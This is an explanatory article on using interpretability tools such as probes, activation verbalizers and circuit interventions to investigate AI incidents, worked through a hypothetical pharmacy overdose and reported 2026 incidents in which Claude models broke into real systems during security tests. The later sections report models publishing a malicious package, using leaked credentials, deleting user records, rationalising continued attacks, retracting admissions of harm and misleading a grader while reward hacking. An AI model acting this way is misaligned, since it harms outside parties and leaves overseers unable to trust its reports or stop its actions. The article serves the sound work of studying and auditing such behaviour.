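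*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, describes the Jacobian lens as likely to be useful but limited in investigations, for example as a source of hypotheses. In its incident investigations, Anthropic used the template lens alongside NLAs and treated agreement between them as meaningful evidence that a concept was encoded. Agreement makes a confabulation less likely, but both methods read the same activations. Both could detect a trace of the leaflet's overdose section there without showing that the model had applied the warning to its answer.

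### Training a probe for one question

A probe requires investigators to decide in advance what they are looking for. To build one for unsafe doses, they would collect activations from examples with safe and unsafe doses. In the simplest method, known as difference in means, they subtract one average from the other and use the result to score new activations:

w = (average for unsafe doses) − (average for safe doses), and score = w · h.

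The investigators then choose a threshold above which the probe flags a dose as unsafe. However, the labels record only whether each dose was unsafe, not whether the model recognised it as unsafe. If the unsafe examples tend to contain larger numbers, the probe may respond to "5 mL" for any medicine. The investigators should therefore include examples with medicines for which 5 mL is correct and 0.5 mL is too little.

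Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a signal found by applying difference in means to simple synthetic code examples. The company's researchers then looked for internet texts that strongly activated the signal and found several, including a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests and one about a program that hid information to cheat. The signal therefore seems to concern gaming a measure in general, not only suspicious code. According to Goodfire, its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

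A probe's false alarm rate matters as much as the number of cases it catches, especially when the behaviour is rare. Across three open models and three benchmarks, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, using a broad definition that included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. Suppose a probe catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If half of all outputs are bad, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If one in 1,000 pharmacy answers contains an unsafe dose, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

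Investigators of a known incident are examining one answer rather than screening thousands, so they can interpret an alarm using the ratio of the probe's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate. Here an alarm multiplies the odds that the property was present by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. That figure holds only if the probe's error rates are the same in the pharmacy as in the test data, which is doubtful for a probe trained on code.

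Independent evidence suggests that such signals can carry over to new settings. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trained simple classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to estimate reward hacking at each token. The classifiers also worked on models with adapters not used in training. But the signal appeared at different points in the chain of thought in different models, so investigators would have to recheck where to look in each one.

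A probe may also detect little more than the wording of a text. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared ways of monitoring models on nine tasks, and on six of them, probes or classifiers based on word frequencies beat monitors built from language models. A word-frequency classifier doesn't use activations. If one identified the unsafe doses as accurately as the pharmacy's probe, the investigators would have little reason to think the probe had detected anything beyond the text.

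### Encoded, used and believed

If all these methods indicated danger at the token before the "5", and none did so for comparable safe doses, the investigators could say that the activations encoded information about danger. They would need different evidence to say that the model used this information or believed the dose was unsafe.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
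| Encoded: someone can recover "unsafe dose" from the activation | Readings that appear for unsafe doses and not for similar safe ones | Later layers may have ignored the information |
| Used: the information affected the choice of digit | The odds of "5" change when investigators remove the information | It may have acted as a loose association with medicines, not as a judgement about this dose |
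| Believed: the model took this dose to be unsafe | Consistent answers and actions across many situations | No measurement observes a belief directly |

Researchers have found that models can encode information that has no obvious effect on their answers. Gong and colleagues gave a model a puzzle with contradictory statements and a similar one without the contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times, but their method found "contradiction between the statements" in the activations only for the contradictory puzzle. The linear probe of Basu and colleagues may be another example. It ranked hazardous patient cases well, although the model failed to flag many of them.

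Information can also influence a decision but be outweighed. Suppose the danger signal in the pharmacy model lowered the score of "5" by 1 relative to "0", but other influences left "5" ahead by 2. At a temperature of 1, with no other likely tokens, the model would write "5" in 88% of runs, compared with 95% without the danger signal. An investigator who checked only whether the top-scoring digit changed would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't used the signal.

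The layer investigators examine can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a plan to rhyme with "rabbit" in Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a poem's first line. They edited the NLA's description to refer to a mouse and replaced the original activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, but the model's rhyme did not change. Adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions worked about half the time. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning, and full replacement consistently produced "mouse". So a description can identify something the model uses even if changing the activation at that layer has no effect.

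One experiment gave clearer evidence that a model used the information it represented. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and used the difference between the two versions to adjust the activation at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random adjustment. Since the edit contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers, this suggests that information about the reward affected the model's choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

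They describe this as evidence of a "latent belief", but elsewhere in the paper note that a model's true beliefs are unobservable. Anthropic also uses mental terms for such findings in other publications. In its plain-language summary of the NLA work, it wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was "internally thinking about how to avoid detection" when it cheated on a training task. The evidence is a set of NLA descriptions that presented a false label in the model's code, "No_macro_used=True", as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic similarly wrote that the later Claude Mythos 5 was "aware", while taking some actions, that they were transgressive.

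After Claude models attacked real systems during security tests, Anthropic first reported, based on the models' written reasoning, that they appeared to believe the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. Its readings of Claude Mythos 5's activations gave only weak evidence that the model's internal state differed from its statements.

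In the pharmacy case, "the assistant knew the dose was unsafe" would suggest to the infant's parents that it had understood the danger and disregarded it. Readings from the activations could support only the narrower statement that, just before the model wrote the "5", its activations contained information associated with unsafe doses. The investigators had not yet established whether that information affected the digit.

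## Testing whether the explanation is true

The pharmacy's investigators could now propose that a feature for a customary teaspoon dose outweighed the leaflet and led the model to write "5". To test this explanation, they would change that feature inside the model and check whether the scores of the two digits move as predicted. The result can mislead them into rejecting a true explanation or accepting a false one.

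### Stating the prediction first

Investigators should write down their prediction before they run the experiment, because intervention tests leave many choices open. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a range of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect. They also describe their choice of intervention strength as somewhat ad hoc. That is reasonable in exploratory work, but a team that tries 10 layers at four strengths runs 40 tests, and some may appear to succeed by chance.

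*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because their analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result from a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing about films or opinions. Across 300 film reviews, an uncorrected analysis found many correlations between the model's activations and whether a review was positive, and a probe using those activations predicted whether a review was positive better than chance.

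A useful prediction for the pharmacy would specify the feature, the layer, the strength of the intervention and the size of the effect. Suppose "5" scored 3 points above "0", and 2 of those points came from the teaspoon feature according to the attribution graph. The investigators could predict that setting the feature to zero will cut the gap to about 1, and agree that a gap above 2.5 would count against their explanation. They should predict the gap rather than the digit, because "5" would still have the top score if the gap fell to 1.

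Investigators have only one incident to test, so they could explore freely on invented questions about other medicines and use those to settle the details of the test. They could then run the final test on the incident once.

### Suppressing and injecting the feature

Suppressing the teaspoon feature in the recorded text shows whether the error depended on it. Injecting the feature into a similar question that the assistant answered correctly shows whether it can produce the error elsewhere. The two results can differ because a feature might be necessary for the overdose but have no effect without another feature that was also active that day.

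Such predictions can be as specific as a single digit. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59, and the graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer each path controlled, but the simple explanation of the digits predicted only one of the two answers.

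Some apparent successes in these tests are almost automatic. Suppose a graph indicates that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the score of "5". Researchers normally hold the attention patterns fixed during the intervention, so the effect of A on B follows from nearly the same arithmetic that produced the arrow between them, and confirming it provides little evidence. The changes in C and in the score are informative, so investigators should count only correct predictions of these as successes.

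The researchers also suppressed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, so graphs are a good guide to which features influence which others, but an investigator can't assume that any particular path is real.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Removing almost anything from a model can make it perform worse, so investigators need to know what removing something irrelevant would do. They could suppress 99 other features that were active at the same token, scaling each change to the same size. If the teaspoon feature were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest effect.

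Changing the activation in a random direction would be a less informative comparison. Ameisen and colleagues note that random directions may fall in parts of the activation that the model hardly uses. If they do, nearly any real feature would look important by comparison.

Removing random parts of the model can be too weak a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that appear to be responsible for a behaviour. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number and type of randomly chosen components. But when the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing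 the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

Those circuits contained components that the model needed for nearly everything, so the pharmacy's investigators should also suppress features that matter for an unrelated question, such as when the shop closes. If that changes the model's stated dose just as much, they have found something the model generally needs, not the cause of this error.

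Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. There is also preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do not solve the problem.

Features need a baseline too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them, using activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for feature interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well the features supported targeted edits. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four designs recovered only 7–9%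 of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

A feature can thus have a sensible name, and editing it can have sensible effects, without it being a unit that the model uses. Investigators should therefore test the teaspoon feature directly instead of relying on the autoencoder's benchmark scores. The study does not show that random features are as good as learned ones, because the restricted autoencoders still learned everything that the researchers had not fixed.

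### Changing the wording, the case and the method

An explanation of the overdose should also hold for questions that differ only in wording. The investigators could ask for the dose in ten different ways, keep the paraphrases that still produce the error, and suppress the same feature in each. If this prevents the error only with the technician's exact words, the feature may represent something about the phrasing. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that circuits can change substantially when researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones, and proposes a way to guarantee stability.

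Matched harmless cases help show what the feature does. If a medicine's leaflet correctly lists 5 mL, the model should still get the dose from the leaflet after the investigators suppress the feature. If it doesn't, the feature probably helps the model write any dose of 5 mL, rather than specifically making it override leaflets.

A second method can catch errors that come from the first. But Li and Subramani found that two methods of finding circuits often disagreed on the same task and model. The average overlap between their circuits was 0.23 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

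Checking whether two methods predict the same outcome would be more useful than checking whether they produce the same diagram. The best second method has different weaknesses from the first. For example, rerunning the assistant with the leaflet's dose changed to 0.4 mL doesn't depend on activations.

### Why a good test can give the wrong answer

Other parts of the model may compensate for whatever the investigators remove. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in which some attention heads were mostly inactive until researchers disabled the heads that normally did the task. In the pharmacy, suppressing the teaspoon feature might take 2 points off the gap while a backup adds back 1.8. The gap would fall only from 3 to 2.8, and the investigators would wrongly reject a true explanation.

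Investigators could check whether later components compensate for the intervention by comparing each one's contribution to the two scores before and after it. If a backup component has become active, they could suppress it too. They should limit how many components they suppress, since removing enough of them will eventually change the answer. Each time they enlarge the suppressed set, they should enlarge the random comparison set to match.

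An intervention can also create an effect that doesn't exist in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for parts of a network that are normally inactive but become active and influence behaviour under an intervention. The risk grows with the strength of the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change an output, and injected features at levels well above their usual range. If the teaspoon feature normally varies between 0 and 4, a test that sets it to −8 may show how the model behaves in a state it never enters in normal use.

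*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how Gemma 3 reports its confidence in an answer, checks whether general disruption could explain the effects of its interventions. The researchers compared how far the interventions moved the activations with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. They also applied the interventions at the next token position, where the activations moved by a similar amount but the effect on the model's stated confidence was very different. General disruption therefore can't explain the result. The check is weaker against a hidden pathway that exists only at the position of interest, because a change of ordinary size can still produce an unusual combination of values.

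The graph may show a computation that the original model does not perform, because the replacement model can match the original's outputs by other means. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to Denmark." A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another across several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides the reinforcement. If the original model uses that chain, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

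The researchers measured this problem by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences then grew from layer to layer. Investigators should therefore be more cautious about an explanation that depends on a long chain of steps.

### When several explanations pass

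More than one explanation can pass every test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that the usual criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check the possibilities by computer.

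In one example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly without the rest of the network. They tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

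The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each might operate. They tested each possible match by intervention, checking whether changing one of the algorithm's internal values had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 distinct matches with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on this kind of intervention test did not establish which algorithm the network used.

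The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to four functions. That might be a reason for optimism about language models, which learn many different tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

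For language models, researchers have mostly studied the milder problem of whether a method finds the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three simple language tasks. They drew 100 new samples with replacement from each set of prompts and searched for the circuit again each time. The table compares their results with those of two other studies. The last column converts the Jaccard index into the number of parts that two circuits with 100 parts each would share.

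| What changed between circuits | Source | Average overlap | Parts shared out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.80 | 89 |
| Sample of prompts, drawn with replacement | Méloux and colleagues | 0.56 | 72 |
| Method of finding the circuit | Li and Subramani | 0.23 | 37 |
| Deliberate search for a different circuit | Chen and colleagues | 0.04 | 8 |

The stability study suggests 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable, and its own average was well below that. Llama's circuits were less stable than GPT-2's. The choice of settings also changed which circuit was found. When one of the Llama models had to name a year later than the one in the prompt, one group of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet they disagreed with the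 full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

Chen and colleagues used a well-known test in which GPT-2 must predict who receives something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, they deliberately searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

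The researchers conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation and that none is simply a backup, but one of their results makes this uncertain. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 1,193 of the second circuit's connections, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. The second circuit could do the task in isolation, but its remaining connections did not keep accuracy above chance once the first circuit was removed. A circuit that can produce an answer alone may not be what produced it in the full model, so in an incident investigation, showing that a circuit is sufficient would be weak evidence that it was responsible.

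### Different diagrams of the same computation

Some of this variety may be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found for one frequency group also worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

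To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. The method detected the difference. It might still have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences between individual features, which the study did not examine.

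Two teams with different graphs of the overdose might be describing the same computation. For the same reason, if the graph for the overdose differs from the graph for a correct answer, the investigators can't conclude from this alone that the model used an unusual mechanism. They would have to show that an intervention based on one graph fails in the other case.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for one model and one task. It varied the analysis instead of the tokens, using only choices from published research. At a fixed size, the circuits were more stable than random ones (instability of 0.27 against 0.42), so they contained some information. But they behaved differently from one another, and their agreement was barely above chance. The analyst's choices may therefore be a more serious source of variation than the choice of examples. Someone who wants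 a particular conclusion could also exploit this freedom, just as people could manipulate older explanation methods without changing a model's predictions.

Nobody has established how far these results apply to the large models involved in recent incidents. The largest model in these circuit studies has 4 billion weights, and the tasks are much simpler than reading a leaflet. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem they found in tiny networks might disappear in larger ones, but argue that someone would have to show why. Llama's results were less stable than GPT-2's, which suggests that the problem might persist, but this compares only two model families.

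Incident investigators have an advantage because they need to explain only one output. Most of these studies look for a circuit that explains a task across many prompts, and much of the instability comes from averaging over them. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers can calculate a component's effect exactly for one fixed prompt and one fixed alternative. The pharmacy's investigators could do this for the recorded question, and the alternative could be a leaflet that lists 0.4 mL. They would still have to justify that choice, since a blank leaflet might make other components look important. The result would also be a poor guide to other patients' questions. Even with exact calculations on GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied across prompts by about half its average size.

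### When a partial explanation is enough

Many researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be unique or complete, as long as it predicts what will happen when someone intervenes. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and cite a dispute that it settled. One group had warned that a popular method could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. The other group, which wanted something different from an explanation, replied that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model's behaviour.

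The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same system with different underlying quantities, but they make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either. If two explanations of the overdose likewise made identical predictions, the pharmacy would have no practical reason to prefer one.

Competing explanations of a model may make the same predictions for the tested cases but different predictions for others. Suppose the teaspoon explanation and the dropped-zero explanation both predict that suppressing a certain feature will correct the label. Either would justify that correction for this question. But they imply that different medicines may be mislabeled, so a successful intervention doesn't show which labels the pharmacy should recall.

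*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to make the pragmatic view precise. It treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a stated set of questions about interventions, and recommends that researchers report how often those answers are wrong. A developer who wants to prevent further overdoses could then accept a partial explanation that predicts the effect of a fix across hundreds of leaflets. But that record of success can't fully establish what happened on one occasion, which is what the infant's parents want to know.

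The investigators should report what remains unexplained. If suppressing the teaspoon feature cut the gap from 3 points to 1.6, the feature accounted for 1.4 points, against a prediction of 2. The remaining 1.6 points would still make the model write "5" in 83% of runs at a temperature of 1. The report should give the predicted and measured reductions, list the tests that failed as well as those that passed, and describe any rival explanation that predicted the same results.

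### How far one signal should move an estimate

Some hypotheses are about an internal state that investigators can't check directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. An investigator would want to know whether a model recognised that its targets were real.

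Suppose a reading of the activations suggests "real target" in 20% of test cases where the model has recognised that the target is real, and in 10% of cases where it has not. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, so this reading doubles the odds that the model has recognised the target as real, just as an alarm from the unsafe-dose probe multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

If the investigator gave the hypothesis a 50% chance before the reading, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, which is a probability of 67%. If they gave it 10%, the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, or 18%. Because the result depends so much on the starting estimate, reporting the ratio separately from the conclusion lets readers apply their own.

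The two rates are uncertain. If they came from 50 cases of each kind, with 10 signals in one group and 5 in the other, the ratio would be 2, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.4. The signal might be worthless, or considerably better than the ratio of 2 suggests. The second rate is the method's false-positive rate, which a court may also ask about. Researchers can control what the model was shown in the test cases, but not what it recognised.

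A long transcript has thousands of tokens, and those where the reading is absent are evidence too. Suppose the reading appears at 10 of 50 tokens. An investigator who counted only those 10, doubling the odds of the hypothesis for each, would go from a probability of 10% to 99%. Each of the other 40 tokens is slight evidence against the hypothesis, with a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89. Including them brings the estimate down to 51%.

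Even 51% assumes that the tokens are independent, which they aren't. They belong to the same text, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If one phrase in the instructions triggers a false reading, it may do so at every position that draws on that phrase. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

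where n is the number of tokens and r is the average correlation between the readings at any two of them. With 50 tokens and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 2.

A sounder approach is to treat the whole transcript as one observation. Researchers would take many transcripts in which they know whether the model had the information, and count how often at least 10 of 50 tokens produce the reading when it did and when it didn't. The ratio of the two rates reflects the dependence between tokens. The researchers would need to fix the threshold of 10 in advance, for the same reason that the pharmacy's investigators should fix their layer and strength.

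How much a second tool adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first tool's. If they are, and both tools have a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 4, which raises a 10% estimate to 31%. If the second tool always gives the same reading as the first, the estimate stays at 18%, the same as with the first tool alone. Separate incidents can also share a source of error. All four cases that Anthropic assessed happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so something in that partner's instructions could cause the same reading in all four.

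## What white-box analysis added in the 2026 investigations

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures from both white-box and behavioural analyses of its four incidents, so their contributions can be compared. All four incidents happened in security tests that the company runs before releasing a model. They involved the production models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an internal research model. Each model had to find a secret piece of information in a fictional company's systems, an exercise known as capture the flag. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The other models got into outside systems while looking for their targets, and Opus 4.7 also copied and deleted user records.

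The immediate cause was a configuration error that left the tests connected to the internet. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds such tests, traces the issue first disclosed on July 30 to a single test scenario and says the company had resolved it before then. Nobody needed a model's internals to find or fix the error. It was harder to tell whether the models had attacked real systems knowingly or by mistake.

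To investigate this, Anthropic's researchers read the models' chains of thought, asked the models follow-up questions at different points in the transcripts, reran the models from edited transcripts, and read their activations with NLAs and the template lens.

### What Mythos 5 wrote and did

Mythos 5 usually wrote that it was in a simulation. To see whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions, it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

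The two percentages are not quite comparable. The fresh copies had to answer a question that the model could ignore during the run. They also hadn't read the instructions, which falsely said there was no internet access. The model had some reason to believe this, so part of the gap may come from a sensible inference from false information. Anthropic gives no figure for outputs from systems that really were simulated. If the copies called most of those real too, the 79% would mean much less.

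The edited transcripts give better evidence because they compare the same model in nearly the same situation. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead mainly because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced those actions.

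When the researchers added a line to a tool output stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 did not publish the package by the original route in any of the reruns, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model therefore distinguished between real and simulated targets to some extent, but it changed its behavior only when told unambiguously that the target was real.

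Soon after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers to the follow-up questions acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though more evidence that the systems were real had built up by then. The software had replaced older material with a summary at about action 870, and the figure jumped to about 40% after a second summary, so some of these changes may reflect what the summaries contained.

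The model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must misreport the model's beliefs, but the contradiction does not show which.

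Another experiment suggests why the model kept going. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read before deciding, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The researchers suspect that the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it would otherwise follow. If so, its written belief that it was in a simulation may be partly a result of its actions.

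### What the activations added

The researchers searched the activations for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. They first used the template lens to score words such as "probably" and "perhaps" on sentences that described the environment as simulated but contained no hedging. These words were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

The difference of 3.4 percentage points is small. If the positions were independent, the researchers would need about 600 in each group for it to exceed its 95% margin of error. Positions in the same sentence are not independent, so they would need more, and Anthropic reports neither the number of positions nor a confidence interval. The control also doesn't show what the model was uncertain about, since a model in a difficult hacking exercise could be unsure of many things besides whether the internet is real. A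 better control would be sentences in which a model correctly describes a simulation.

The NLA gave a more direct reading. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text neither used the word "real" nor questioned the simulation. Excluding text that did either was a useful precaution, because an NLA can pick up nearby words.

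Anthropic reports no control for the 19%, such as applying the same NLA to a test that really was simulated and counting how often it produced the same reading. The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of descriptions read per action, which Anthropic doesn't report either. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of giving this reading falsely, 200 descriptions per action would produce it in 18% of actions.

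"Real" is also ambiguous. In one published example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA's description was that a real checkout page had loaded. "Real" might mean that the page belonged to a real company, or only that it had loaded properly instead of showing an error message.

A verbalizer can also make inferences of its own. If this one began as a copy of Mythos 5, like the verbalizers of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it might recognise signs of a real system as readily as the copies in the fresh-copy test did, even if Mythos 5 had not concluded during the run that the system was real.

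The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. In 103 of them (4%), they found a stable signal of rationalisation. They counted a signal as stable if it covered at least 10 tokens of the answer in at least three of five repeated NLA readings. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Repeating the readings guards against confabulations that appear by chance, but not against those that the NLA tends to produce for this kind of text.

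Anthropic offers a benign reading of these descriptions. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it probably would have continued the task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" could be a fair summary of that text without revealing any hidden motive. Because the phrase would fit either a sincere or an insincere argument, the description alone can't show which one the model was writing.

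### Which readings have a comparison

The internal research model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while searching for it. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real, decided that it was a replica, and later broke into an outside company's system.

Anthropic asked this model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA produced a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that its targets were real and chose to stop.

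| White-box reading | Rate | Reported comparison | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words, Mythos 5 | 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in a matched control | What the uncertainty concerned |
| "This is real", Mythos 5 | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None | How often it appears in a genuine simulation |
| Rationalisation, Mythos 5 | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None | Whether it only describes the text |
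| Rationalisation, internal model | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where the model stopped | The size of the comparison group |

If the comparison group was the 15 other answers in which the model said it would not proceed, finding no signal in them would be weak evidence. At a rate of 10 in 210, the chance of seeing no signal in 15 answers is about 48%. It would take about 60 answers to bring that chance down to 5%.

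Even a large group of answers in which the model stops would not rule out the benign reading. Those answers contain no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only summarised text would not describe one. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers could collect answers in which a model argues, correctly and on good evidence, that its environment is simulated. If "building a justification" appeared just as often for those answers, the phrase would not indicate bad faith. Asking the pharmacy's assistant about a medicine for which 5 mL is the right dose is the same kind of control.

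The two models' rationalisation rates are also oddly similar, at 4% and 5%, given how differently the models responded when the researchers challenged them. In every answer, the internal model at least partly conceded that its reasoning was biased, and in 28% of answers it went on to conclude that its environment was real. Mythos 5 more often defended its position. The rates needn't differ, because the researchers asked the two models different questions, but they do little to explain why the models' responses differed.

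Outside the follow-up answers, the white-box methods found less in the internal model. The NLA consistently indicated rationalisation at one point in the transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real and while it was still giving reasons to carry on. Otherwise, the researchers found no sign in its reasoning of withheld uncertainty or an unwritten belief that the environment was real. This slightly strengthens the Mythos 5 readings because it shows that the tools don't indicate hidden doubt in every transcript, but one transcript from a different model can't replace a proper control.

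Behavioural tests also revealed more about the internal model. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from its testing period to be real, while the model had judged only 31% to be real in its own reasoning. It concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of reruns of this period, so its original conclusion was not a rare result. In the original run, it eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same chance of stopping in every later block of 10 actions, and these decisions were independent, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether they are independent. If they are strongly correlated, a model that doesn't stop early might never stop.

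The researchers also gave the internal model an approved way to abandon the task. When they reran the model from the point where its target had gone down, it took this option every time, within four turns. Test designers can apply this result by adding such an option.

### An incident explained from text alone

Anthropic explained the Opus 4.7 incident without reporting any white-box results. The model had searched for its fictional target and found a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the site as a real website with real users. When asked, it answered that the company was real in 89% of answers, and that it had permission to access the system in 75%. Its mistake therefore seemed to be about whether it had permission.

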